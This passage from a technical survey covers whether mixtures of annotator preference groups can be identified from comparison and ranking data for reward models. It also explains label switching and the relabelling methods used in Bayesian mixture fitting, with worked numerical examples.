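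This result assumes that people abstain exactly when they have no preference. An annotator who skips hard comparisons to save time will look indifferent, and an indifferent annotator who feels obliged to answer will seem to have a preference. An abstention also doesn't show whether the person found the two responses equally good, found them impossible to compare, or refused to answer.

### Several different questions

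A group is defined by how views on different questions are related. Learning this requires the same people to answer several different questions, because repeating one question gives no information about it.

The standard tool is a latent class model, which assigns each person to one of $r$ classes. Each class has its own probability of choosing response 1 on each question. Within a class, a person's answers to different questions are independent. The probabilities can take any values, so the model does not require the logistic curve that the results for anonymous votes relied on.

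Two answers per person are not enough to identify the model. With two classes and two questions, the model has five unknowns (one mixing weight and four choice probabilities), but the joint distribution of the answers has only three independent numbers. With three questions, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. Matching counts don't prove that the solution is unique, but a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal does, and Allman and colleagues build their results on it.

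For each question $j$, write a matrix $M_j$ with one row per class, listing the probabilities of the possible answers. Its Kruskal rank $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If all classes have positive weight and

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2$$

then the joint distribution of the three answers determines every class's probabilities and weight, up to renumbering. With two classes, $I_j$ equals 2 whenever the classes answer question $j$ with different probabilities. Three such questions give $2+2+2 = 6$, which is exactly what the condition requires.

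The third answer helps because it lets us divide people into two sets by how they answered that question. Both sets contain the same two classes, and within each class the probabilities for the first two questions are unchanged. Only the proportions of the classes differ. This gives us two tables of answers to the first two questions, and only one set of within-class probabilities (up to the numbering of the classes) can produce both.

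Exactly opposed groups pass this test easily. Suppose two equal groups each choose their favoured response 80% of the time and disagree about the favourite on every question. Each question splits 50:50, as it would if everyone tossed a coin. But over three questions, 52% of people choose the same group's favourite every time, compared with 25% of coin tossers. An identifier linking each person's answers therefore makes it possible to detect these groups, whose preferences cancel out in anonymous votes.

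For more classes, Allman and colleagues divide the questions into three batches and treat each batch as a single question with more possible answers. With four classes and five questions, two batches contain two questions each and so have four possible patterns of answers, while the last has one question and two possible answers. The ranks are typically 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10. In general, $p$ yes-or-no questions are enough for generic identifiability if

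$$p \ge 2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$$

That means three questions for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer questions may be enough in some cases. Four questions are not enough for three classes, as the earlier model with 14 parameters showed.

The theorem also takes the number of classes as given, which matters a great deal for finding groups. Consider two populations answering three questions:

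- In the first, half the people choose response 1 with probability 75% on every question, and the other half do so with probability 25%.
- In the second, one eighth always choose response 1, one eighth always choose response 2, and three quarters choose at random.

Each pattern of three answers has the same probability in both populations. With three answers per person, only one two-class model fits, but a three-class model fits just as well. A fourth question of the same kind would distinguish the two populations only slightly, since all four answers would be the same for 32.0% of people in the first and 34.4% in the second.

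Independence within a group can fail too. If some members care about length more strongly than others, answers to questions about length will be correlated within the group, and fitting the model may split the group as a result. The theorem also requires the joint distribution of answers to the same questions, so it gives no guarantee for typical preference datasets, in which each annotator sees different prompts.

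### Enough answers to skip the groups

With enough answers from one person, a developer could estimate that person's reward directly and would not need groups at all. Chidambaram and colleagues give the condition for a linear reward $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$. For each comparison,

$$\beta^\top\big(\psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2)\big) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing $y_1$. Stack the differences in features into a matrix $U$ with one row per comparison and one column per feature. If the columns of $U$ are linearly independent (full rank), these equations have a single solution for $\beta$.

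For instance, suppose two responses differ only by one unit of relevance, and a person chooses the more relevant one 88% of the time. Their weight on relevance is then $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. But if no comparison varies style, their weight on style can't be determined, however many answers they give.

A reward with $d$ features therefore needs at least $d$ suitably different comparisons from every person. This is manageable for three features but not for a reward model based on a language model's internal representation, which may have thousands of dimensions. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the requirement grows as reward models become richer. Solving the equations also requires knowing $p$, but a single answer shows only which response the person chose on one occasion. Mixture models need fewer answers per person because they pool the answers of everyone in a component, so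 each person has to give only enough answers to indicate which component fits.

### Rankings

Rankings also provide linked answers. If an annotator ranks four responses, the ranking contains six pairwise comparisons that all come from the same person, even when the dataset has no identifiers. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier proofs for mixtures of ranking models relied on this link, which separate pairwise votes lack. A developer who splits rankings into pairs and shuffles them loses this link.

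The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{\sum_{s=t}^{m} e^{r(y_s)}}$$

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study data in which each person ranks all $m$ responses and the mixture has $k$ components. They prove three results:

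- If $m \le 2k-1$, the mixture is not strictly identifiable.
- Two components are strictly identifiable, up to numbering, if $m \ge 4$.
- If $m \ge 6$ and $k \le \lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, the mixture is generically identifiable.

The exclamation mark is a factorial, so the last limit rises quickly:

| Responses ranked | Strict identifiability fails from | Proved generically identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
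| 4 | 3 components | 2 components |
| 6 | 4 components | 2 components |
| 8 | 5 components | 6 components |
| 10 | 6 components | 24 components |

With eight responses, a mixture of five components appears in both columns. The two results are compatible because the negative one relies on a special kind of mixture, in which every component values all the responses equally except one. A ranking from such a mixture gives information only about the position of the exceptional response. That gives $m-1$ independent probabilities, while the $k$ components have $2k-1$ unknowns (a reward each for the exceptional response, plus the weights). If $m \le 2k-1$, there are too few equations. Real responses are rarely tied in this way, so the generic result is more relevant for most data.

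The proof of the generic result again uses Kruskal's theorem. Zhao and colleagues divide the responses into three non-overlapping sets. In a Plackett-Luce component, the order within one set is independent of the order within another, so one ranking works like three separate answers from the same person. Eight responses can be divided into sets of three, three and two, which have six, six and two possible orders. Six components then satisfy the condition of Allman and colleagues, since $6+6+2 = 14 = 2 \times 6 + 2$.

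Zhao and colleagues apply their results to Gormley and Murphy's well-known four-component mixture model of voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. For four components, the negative result applies whenever there are fewer than eight candidates, and the generic theorem requires at least six. Different blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. The published blocs may still be right, but neither theorem settles whether they are unique for typical parameter values, so their uniqueness needs a separate argument.

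### How many responses an annotator sees at once

In these theorems, every annotator ranks every response. A dataset may instead contain hundreds of responses, with each annotator seeing only three. The total number of responses and the number each annotator sees then have different effects.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, a method for fitting mixtures to rankings, give an example with four responses. In the first population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Nobody makes errors. Here is what annotators would report if they saw only three of the four:

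| Responses shown | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC and BAC, half each | ABC and BAC, half each |
| A, B, D | ABD and BAD, half each | ABD and BAD, half each |
| A, C, D | ACD and ADC, half each | ACD and ADC, half each |
| B, C, D | BCD and BDC, half each | BCD and BDC, half each |

The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Rankings of three items can't distinguish them because no set of three contains both pairs. Rankings of all four can, and so can asking each person to compare A with B and then C with D. A few pairwise answers from the same person can therefore replace a longer ranking.

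Zhao and Xia prove more generally that a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce components is not strictly identifiable if annotators never rank or choose among more than $2k-1$ responses at a time, no matter how many responses the dataset contains. For two components, sets of three are therefore not enough. Rankings of four responses are enough, and so are single choices from sets of two, three and four combined.

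Generic identifiability is again easier. Zhang and colleagues prove that choices among three responses generically identify two components if there are at least four responses overall. The theorem doesn't cover the example of Li and colleagues, because Plackett-Luce components always make some errors and the groups in the example never do. But groups that make few errors come close to that example. Suppose each group's rewards are evenly spaced, 2 units apart, so that it prefers the higher of two neighbouring responses 88% of the time. The two populations' choices from sets of two or three then differ by at most 4.3 percentage points. If the spacing is 4 units, the largest difference is 0.9 points, so firm preferences make groups hard to recognise in short rankings. The same firmness makes them easy to recognise in long rankings. With the same spacing, the order A, B, C, D appears in 47%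 of full rankings from the first population and less than 2% of those from the second.

Li and colleagues lengthen rankings by generating extra responses with a language model and placing them below all the responses that people ranked, which adds no new information from annotators. They prove that mixtures over such extended sets are identifiable if there are at least as many extra responses as components and each component gives the extra responses different rewards. However, the proof covers data in which an extra response can appear anywhere in the ranked part, while the method always puts it last. In a check of this assumed order with reward models trained on particular criteria, over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones.

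### One choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues argue for a smaller change to the interface, showing three responses and asking for the best. One such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, even if the data are anonymous and the distribution is not a mixture of a few types.

This is because opposite values no longer cancel. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have length scores of $-1$, 0 and 1, and half the population has a weight of 2 on length while the other half has a weight of $-2$. Every pairwise vote splits 50:50. When people choose among all three, the short and long responses get 44% each and the medium one gets only 12%, while random choice would give each a third. The medium response's low share reveals the split in the population.

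The general result is a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012 about the random coefficients logit model, in which each person has a linear reward with weights $\beta$ and chooses according to the logistic formula. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the distribution $f(\beta)$ is identifiable under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary over an open set that contains zero.
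- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The moments $m_l = \int \lVert\beta\rVert^l f(\beta)\,d\beta$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$.

The condition on moments ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, but distributions with very heavy tails, such as the log-normal, don't. The condition on features is harder to meet because the features must vary continuously and in every direction. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a refusal, violates it. The feature-based models for pairwise votes already assume independence.

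This theorem is compatible with the finding that sets of three can't strictly identify even two Plackett-Luce components, because the two models connect responses differently. Zhao and Xia give each response in a fixed list its own reward in each component, so each new response adds unknowns. In the model of Fox and colleagues, a person's weights apply to all responses, so every new combination of features adds an equation about the same distribution. The result therefore depends on knowing the right features and on the reward being linear in them. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension to other reward models open. Their simulation met the theorem's conditions only loosely, because its features took just three values, and three-way choices gave a modest gain for the two opposed personalities.

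### Quality thresholds and annotator characteristics

Another possible signal is an anchor question, which is a question about one response on its own. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models each response's reward as a normal distribution with its own mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these values, because doubling every $r$ and $s$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

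Their remedy is to ask whether each response exceeds a low threshold $a_1$ and a high threshold $a_2$. If the shares of positive answers are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding quantiles of the standard normal distribution, then

$$s = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = a_1 + s z_1$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, for example, shares of 84% and 50% imply a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how much opinions of a response vary, but not whether the same people like the same responses, so it doesn't identify groups. Fang and colleagues also took their threshold labels from existing reward models and AI judges, and the spread of those scores may not match the disagreement among human annotators.

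Known characteristics of annotators, such as age, can also help identify groups. In *Generalized Random Utility Models with Multiple Types*, Azari Soufiani, Diao and colleagues let each hidden type respond differently to the combination of a person's characteristics and an option's features. As age varies, each type contributes its own curve to the choice probabilities, and the shape of the combined curve can reveal the individual curves. Their theorem states that rankings then determine the number of types, their shares and their parameters if the characteristics vary continuously, the options' features differ enough, and the noise has a suitable distribution, such as the normal.

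The theorem omits an exception that arises with only two responses. If the responses are equally attractive apart from the effect of age, and two equally large types react to age in exactly opposite ways, the vote is 50:50 at every age.

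## Label switching: the same groups under different numbers

The data can determine a mixture's components but not how they are numbered. This causes problems in a Bayesian fit, which averages over many solutions that may number the components differently.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards and mixing weights before seeing any data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Mixture posteriors rarely have a usable formula, so researchers sample from them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler moves from one set of parameter values to the next so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each set of values is called a draw, and one run of the sampler is called a chain.

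### Why there are K! copies

Renumbering the components doesn't change the likelihood, because it only reorders the terms of a sum. Most priors also treat the components alike, for example by giving every component's rewards the same normal distribution. Renumbering then leaves the posterior unchanged too. With $K$ components, each region of high probability therefore appears in $K!$ equal copies, one for each numbering, which is 2 copies for two components, 24 for four and about 3.6 million for ten. More data makes each copy narrower but doesn't make any copy more probable than the others.

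Suppose annotators choose between a cautious response and a bold one. One component has a weight of 0.7 and values the cautious response 2 units more. The other has a weight of 0.3 and values it 1 unit less. Both numberings are equally probable, so the posterior means for component 1 are

$$\text{weight: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) = 0.5, \qquad \text{reward difference: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.5$$

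Component 2 has the same means, so together they describe two identical groups of equal size that choose the cautious response 62% of the time, whereas the actual components choose it 88% and 27% of the time. *Label switching in mixture models*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, notes that the posterior mean weight in a two-component mixture is 1/2 whatever the data. In *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, Stephens (2000) warned that because of this, the common practice of reporting posterior means often leads to "nonsensical answers".

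### What happens to "group 1 prefers caution"

In this example, the posterior probability that component 1 prefers caution is 50%, however strong the evidence that one component prefers caution and the other doesn't. The statement "the larger component prefers caution" avoids this problem because it identifies the component by its size instead of its number. With enough data, the posterior probability of that statement is close to 100%.

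Intervals fail in the same way. If each reward difference has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 within one numbering, the 95% interval for component 1 runs from about −1.2 to 2.2. The data rule out most of that interval for both components.

Label switching also makes membership probabilities computed from the raw draws useless. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) fitted a two-component mixture to body measurements of 1,000 crabs that a biologist suspected came from two subspecies. In the raw draws, every crab had a probability of about 1/2 of belonging to component 1. Once the components were numbered consistently, the same draws separated the crabs far more clearly.

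Label switching can make chains appear not to have converged even when they have found the same groups. The usual convergence statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. Stan's case study *identifying mixture models* fits a mixture to 1,000 simulated observations from two normal distributions centred on −2.75 and 2.75. R-hat exceeded 50 for both estimated centres, and their posterior means were −1.33 and 1.47. All four chains had found the same two components, but the numbering in one chain was the reverse of that in the other three. R-hat was 1.00 for the log posterior density, which doesn't depend on the numbering.

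A chain that switches labels only occasionally is more misleading. If it spends 80% of its draws in one numbering of the caution example, component 1 gets an average weight of 0.62 and an average reward difference of 1.4. These averages mostly reflect when the chain happened to switch, even though they look like plausible values for a group.

Labels can also switch between separate fits. Suppose a developer refits the model after a month, and component 1 goes from a weight of 0.7 and a preference for caution to a weight of 0.3 and a preference for boldness. The annotators may not have changed, because the new fit may have given the same groups different numbers.

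### A chain that never switches

A chain that stays in one numbering is not evidence that the solution is unique, even if its means and intervals look sensible. Renumbering the groups gives other regions with exactly the same posterior probability, and the chain has failed to reach them, so it could equally have missed a region with different components.

Jasra and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 data points from four well-separated normal distributions. They used a Gibbs sampler, a type of MCMC that repeatedly updates some parameters while holding the others fixed. In 150,000 iterations it recovered the four centres well but visited only one of the 24 copies. A second sampler, which temporarily flattened the posterior to make moving between copies easier, visited 22. Jasra and colleagues therefore treat visits to all the copies as a minimum requirement for convergence.

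Other statisticians consider those visits redundant, since every copy contains the same information. A sampler can produce the copies with little computation by renumbering its components at random after each step, but this removes the warning without helping the sampler reach different solutions. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015) point out in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* that a sampler that rarely switches labels but otherwise explores well would be a simple and effective solution. The difficulty is reducing label switching without also hindering the sampler's other moves.

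Starting every chain near the same solution doesn't help either. The chains may then give similar estimates, and an R-hat close to 1, only because none of them left the starting region.

### Expectation-maximisation and neural ensembles

The same symmetry affects expectation-maximisation, because the likelihood has $K!$ equal maxima. Each run ends at a single point, so it uses only one numbering, which is harmless by itself. But Stan's *Inferences supported by mixtures* warns that the numbering can differ between optimisation runs. The averaging problem therefore returns if a researcher refits the mixture to many resampled datasets and uses the spread of the "component 1" estimates as a standard error.

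Swapping two networks in a mixture of neural reward models, along with their mixing weights, also leaves every prediction unchanged. If the weights depend on the prompt, the outputs that produce them must be swapped too. Random initialisation determines which network learns which pattern, so network 1 in one training run may not correspond to network 1 in the next.

### Sorting the components

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint. The researcher picks one parameter, such as the reward difference on a reference pair, and numbers the components in each draw from lowest to highest by that parameter's value. *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* (2025), which groups the items being compared rather than the people comparing them, sorts its groups this way by strength. Everything that depends on the numbering must follow the new order. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling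 in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) applies the sorted order even to its convergence diagnostics.

Sorting works well when the chosen parameter clearly separates the components. In Stan's case study, ordering the two centres brought R-hat down to 1 and gave estimates of −2.73 and 2.87.

Sorting components by a parameter mixes them up when their values of that parameter are close. Suppose two components have reward differences of 1.0 and 1.1 on a caution pair, and each estimate has an independent standard deviation of 0.3. Sorting by caution then puts them in the wrong order in about 41% of draws. If their reward differences on a length pair are 2 and −2, the sorted averages are only about 0.4 and −0.4, so most of the disagreement about length disappears.

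Jasra and colleagues found this kind of failure in real data when they fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies and sorted the components by average velocity. Two of the sorted components still had several peaks in their posterior distributions. The lowest average was 8.07 thousand km/s after sorting but 9.71 under a better relabelling method, and the second lowest was 16.46 after sorting but 19.01 under the better method.

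Sometimes no single parameter distinguishes all the groups. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) gives the example of clusters where some differ only in their means and others only in their variances. A similar situation is likely in reward models with many features, since one pair of groups may differ on caution and another on length.

Sorting the components by preference for caution also guarantees that component 2 has a stronger preference for caution than component 1 in 100% of draws, even if the data barely distinguish them.

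### Stephens's relabelling method

Stephens's method uses the membership probabilities of all annotators rather than a single parameter. Suppose one draw gives three annotators probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of belonging to component 1, and another gives them 0.15, 0.1 and 0.85. Swapping the two component numbers in the second draw changes its probabilities to 0.85, 0.9 and 0.15, close to those in the first.

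Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, a software package with eight relabelling methods, sets out the steps:

1. Start with any numbering for each draw.
2. Average the membership probabilities over draws, which gives a value $q_{jk}$ for each annotator $j$ and component $k$.
3. Renumber each draw to bring its membership probabilities $\gamma_{jk}$ as close as possible to these averages, by minimising
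$$\sum_j \sum_k \gamma_{jk} \log \frac{\gamma_{jk}}{q_{jk}}$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total over all draws stops falling.

This method's loss is the quantity in step 3, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The procedure can stop at a numbering that is only locally best, so Jasra and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points. It also requires every membership probability from every draw, which comes to 50 million numbers for 10,000 draws, 1,000 annotators and five components.

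Changing the loss can change the numbering. Jasra and colleagues argue that relabelling amounts to an ordering constraint that the algorithm finds automatically. On the crab data, for example, Stephens's method sorted the components by their means. Different methods usually agree when the posterior's only peaks are renumbered copies of one another. If some peaks represent different groupings, there may be no correct way to match their components.

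### Matching every draw to a reference

Another approach is to choose one draw as a reference, or pivot, and renumber the components in every other draw to resemble it. The pivot is often the draw with the highest posterior density. The draws can be compared by their components' parameters or by which annotators are assigned to each component. *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model* (2026) uses the second comparison.

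For example, suppose a pivot and another draw each sort 100 annotators into three components, with these overlaps:

| | Draw's component 1 | Draw's component 2 | Draw's component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot's component 1 | 5 | 38 | 7 |
| Pivot's component 2 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Pivot's component 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

The best renumbering exchanges the draw's components 1 and 2, so that 38 + 27 + 13 = 78 annotators have the same component in both. All six renumberings of three components are easy to check, but ten components have 3.6 million for every draw. Finding the best one is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves without checking them all. The same matching can align separate runs of expectation-maximisation or separately trained neural mixtures.

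Matching always returns a best renumbering, even when the agreement is poor, so a researcher should report the agreement too. Here, 22 annotators changed components, a sign of uncertainty that would not be visible from the new numbers alone. Jasra and colleagues warn that a pivot at the highest peak ignores smaller peaks and so may impose an unsuitable numbering on draws from them.

Egidi and colleagues use individuals as pivots. Applied to preference data, their method would choose one annotator from each component, ideally so that no two ever share a component, and number the components in each draw by where these annotators fall. The method fails when a draw puts two pivots together or has more or fewer occupied components than pivots, so Egidi and colleagues delete those draws. This keeps the numbering consistent but discards evidence, because a draw that puts two pivots together suggests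 that their groups may not be distinct.

### Unequal priors

A researcher can also break the symmetry by giving the components different priors. This makes most sense when the researcher has outside information about the groups, such as an earlier survey that found a cautious majority and a bold minority.

Stan's case study shows that even strong priors can fail in practice. Its priors favoured a centre near 4 for component 1 and near −4 for component 2. With 100 observations, all four chains settled on the favoured numbering, but with 1,000, R-hat was again about 50. The output suggests that the prior did concentrate the posterior on the favoured numbering, but one chain apparently got stuck in the other, where the log posterior density was about 180 units lower and there was practically no probability. The case study gives a different explanation, that a large dataset can overwhelm the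 prior and leave substantial probability on the disfavoured numbering.

### Sampling only one copy

Sorting draws after sampling doesn't help a sampler that had trouble moving between copies. *Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) instead confines the sampler to a region containing exactly one copy, such as the region where the components are in order. A neural network learns the shape of the posterior there and proposes new draws. The method also computes a convergence diagnostic between 0 and 1, where values near 0 give no assurance that the chain converges.

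Hu compared the methods on 500 observations from three normal distributions centred on 0, 3 and 6. An ordinary sampler with the same kind of network accepted almost none of its proposed moves, yet relabelling its draws by sorting them gave centres of −0.16, 2.99 and 5.99. The folded sampler accepted 96% of its proposals and gave similar estimates. Its diagnostic was 0.878, compared with practically 0 for the ordinary sampler. Accurate estimates after relabelling are therefore no evidence that the chain explored the posterior.

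Folding requires an exact symmetry that the researcher knows in advance. It also works best when the boundary of the region passes through values of low probability, which it doesn't if components are similar. On vibration data from a tall building with three closely spaced frequencies, the diagnostic reached only 0.0018. Folding removes only renumbered copies, so if the posterior also has peaks with different groupings, the sampler still has to find them.

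### When switching changes the baseline

Renumbering the components does not always fix label switching, because some parameters are defined relative to a particular component. In *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection*, Heaney, Healy and colleagues (2025) studied questionnaires about the sleep of 148 children. Their model sorts the children into classes and uses characteristics such as an autism diagnosis to predict the class. Each coefficient describes how a characteristic changes the log-odds of belonging to one class instead of the baseline class, which is always the last one. If the numbers switch so that a different class is last, that class becomes the baseline and all the coefficients change meaning.

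The same would happen in a preference mixture that predicts membership from annotators' ages. Suppose the age coefficients for components A, B and C are 1.0, 0.4 and 0, with C as the baseline. If a switch makes A the baseline, the same relationships give coefficients of 0, −0.6 and −1.0. Averaging the two draws after restoring the names A, B and C, but not the baseline, gives B a coefficient of −0.1. Greater age would then seem to slightly lower the odds of belonging to B rather than C, when it actually raises them.

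The correction of Heaney and colleagues is to subtract the intended baseline's coefficient in every draw after relabelling:

$$\beta_g' = \beta_g - \beta_G$$

Here $G$ is the intended baseline. In the second draw, subtracting C's −1.0 from each coefficient brings back 1.0, 0.4 and 0.

### Quantities that need no relabelling

A label-invariant quantity has the same value under every numbering, so a researcher can compute it in each draw and average the results without relabelling anything. The order of these steps matters. Averaging the parameters first brings the original problem back, as the last column shows for the caution example:

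| Quantity | First numbering | Second numbering | Computed from averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of component 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reward difference in component 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted share choosing the cautious response | 69.7% | 69.7% | 62.2% |
| Probability that two random annotators share a component | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Reward difference averaged over components by weight | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

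Only the first two rows depend on the numbering, so a developer who needs just predicted choices or an average reward can ignore label switching, provided the sampler has explored the posterior well. However, the average reward hides the disagreement between components, so it doesn't help describe the groups.

The probability that two annotators share a component is still useful. With annotator-linked data, it is the proportion of draws that put them in the same component. Computing it for every pair gives a table of similarities, from which a researcher can build a single grouping. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends letting the sampler switch labels freely and then finding the grouping that best captures what the draws have in common. It also warns that samplers that forbid switching give biased estimates when the posterior is too broad for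 one numbering to represent.

### What a consistent number cannot show

Malsiner-Walli and colleagues point out that standard relabelling methods return numbered components whether or not the mixture suits the data. To check whether it does, their own method treats each component in each draw as a point, ignores its number, and looks for separate clusters among the points. If there are none, the fit doesn't support distinct components.

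Jasra and colleagues give an example in which relabelling worked but the components remained doubtful. They fitted two components to the heights of 454 plants known to be of two types. After relabelling, one component had a weight of 80%, although the original analysis had put the split at about 57% to 43%. They concluded that the numbering was correct but that one component was enough to explain the heights, even though there were two types of plant.

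The opposite error is possible with preference data. As shown earlier, occasional careless clicks can produce the same anonymous votes as a small minority with exactly opposite values. Relabelling can give that minority component the same number in every draw, but it can't show that any annotator holds those values.

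## Posteriors with different groupings, and the number of groups

Relabelling works when every draw has the same components under different numbers. Papastamoulis calls two assignments of individuals to components equivalent if renumbering the components turns one into the other. A posterior can also contain assignments that are not equivalent, and relabelling cannot reconcile them.

A posterior can support different groupings of the annotators in several ways. It may have separate modes (regions of high probability) that divide the annotators differently. It may have a ridge, a line of parameter values that all have the same likelihood. Or the model may have more components than are needed to fit the data, and the surplus ones end up empty or duplicate others.

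### Two ways to divide the same annotators

Suppose half of the annotators prefer cautious responses and half prefer bold ones. Within each half, 50% prefer long responses and 50% prefer short ones. Each annotator answers three questions about caution and three about length, and follows their preference 80% of the time. There are four groups, but the researcher fits only two components.

One solution separates the cautious annotators from the bold ones, and length has no effect on preferences in either component. Another separates the annotators by their preference for length, and caution has no effect in either component. By symmetry, the two solutions fit equally well on average. A small change to either makes the fit worse, so they are separate modes.

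If a sampler spent half its draws in each mode, relabelling would still number the components consistently. But averaging across draws might produce a component that chooses the cautious response 65% of the time and the long response 65% of the time. No draw contains such a component, and readers could wrongly conclude from it that people who prefer cautious responses also prefer long ones.

In a large sample, chance usually makes one mode dominate. With 1,000 annotators, random variation typically makes the log-likelihoods of the two divisions differ by about 20 units, so the posterior odds for one division are hundreds of millions to one. A new sample from the same population would favour the other division half the time, so a posterior probability close to 100% does not guarantee that a grouping will reappear in new data.

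### A ridge between indifference and opposition

On a ridge, the alternatives form a continuous line. Suppose a share $a$ of people firmly prefer response 1, a share $b$ firmly prefer response 2, and the remaining share $c$ are indifferent and choose at random. The votes are anonymous. The probability of a vote for response 1 is

$$a + \frac{c}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

so the votes determine only $a - b$, the share for minus the share against. If response 1 gets 60% of a very large number of votes, $a - b = 0.2$. The share against can then be anything from 0 to 0.4, with $a = b + 0.2$ and $c = 0.8 - 2b$. This line includes the 60/40 population described earlier and the others that produce the same votes.

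A uniform prior makes every combination of the three shares equally probable. The votes rule out combinations away from the line, but the likelihood is the same at every point on it. The posterior for the share against therefore becomes uniform between 0 and 0.4, and remains so however many more votes the researcher collects. Its mean is 0.2, but an estimate that "20% of annotators are opposed" would only be the midpoint of the possible values.

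A different prior gives a different minority. Let the prior density be proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}$, so that $\alpha = 1$ is the uniform prior and larger values favour indifference. With unlimited votes and $a - b = 0.2$, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Indifferent share expected before seeing votes | Posterior mean of share against | 95% interval for share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 8% | 0.3% to 24% |
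| 1 | 33% | 20% | 1% to 39% |
| 1/4 | 11% | 32% | 4% to 40% |

Expectation-maximisation uses no prior here, but its result depends on the starting point instead.

When the algorithm starts with 80%, 33% or 10% indifferent and equal shares for and against, it ends with 3%, 24% or 35% against, respectively. All three solutions have the same likelihood.

Convergence checks may not reveal a ridge, because chains can move freely along it and give similar results. The width of the posterior interval is more informative. For an ordinary parameter, four times as much data roughly halves the width, but along a ridge the width stops shrinking.

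### Empty and duplicate components

Suppose all annotators share the same preferences and the researcher fits two components. The model can reproduce the data if one component has all the weight and the other has any rewards, or if both have the same rewards and the weight is divided between them in any proportion. With more components there are more possibilities. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) notes that if the model has $G$ components and only $G_0$ are needed, there are $\binom{G}{G_0}$ ways to choose which ones to keep. If the model has five components and two are enough, there are 10 ways.

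An empty component still has rewards in the output, but they come from the prior. A duplicate component is harder to notice because it has substantial weight and its rewards may be precise. Membership probabilities can help identify duplicates. If two components have identical rewards, every answer is equally likely under both, so each annotator's probability splits between them in the same proportion.

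The prior on the mixing weights affects which of these outcomes occurs. The usual choice is a symmetric Dirichlet prior, with density proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha-1}$, where a small $\alpha$ favours weights close to zero. Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen proved a theorem about this in 2011, which they restate with co-authors in van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*. If each component has $d$ free parameters, then as the sample size $n$ grows:

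- If $\alpha < d/2$, the surplus components empty at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.
- If $\alpha > d/2$, two or more components tend to merge, each keeping a non-negligible weight.

There is no definite result at exactly $d/2$. According to *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021), Rousseau and Mengersen conjectured that the posterior has no stable limit in this case.

*A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) illustrates the theorem by fitting two components to 1,000 observations from a single normal distribution. Only the mean of each component is free, so the threshold for $\alpha$ is 1/2. The theorem predicts duplicate components for $\alpha = 1$ and an almost empty component for $\alpha = 0.1$, and the paper's sampler reproduced this behaviour. In a Bradley-Terry mixture over five responses, each component has four free rewards, which raises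 the threshold to 2. Even a uniform prior on the weights ($\alpha = 1$) would therefore favour emptying the extra component.

The theorem assumes that the components have the right shape and that the mixture satisfies a strong form of identifiability. Anonymous votes on five responses don't meet the second condition if the researcher fits three components, as the earlier count of equations and unknowns showed.

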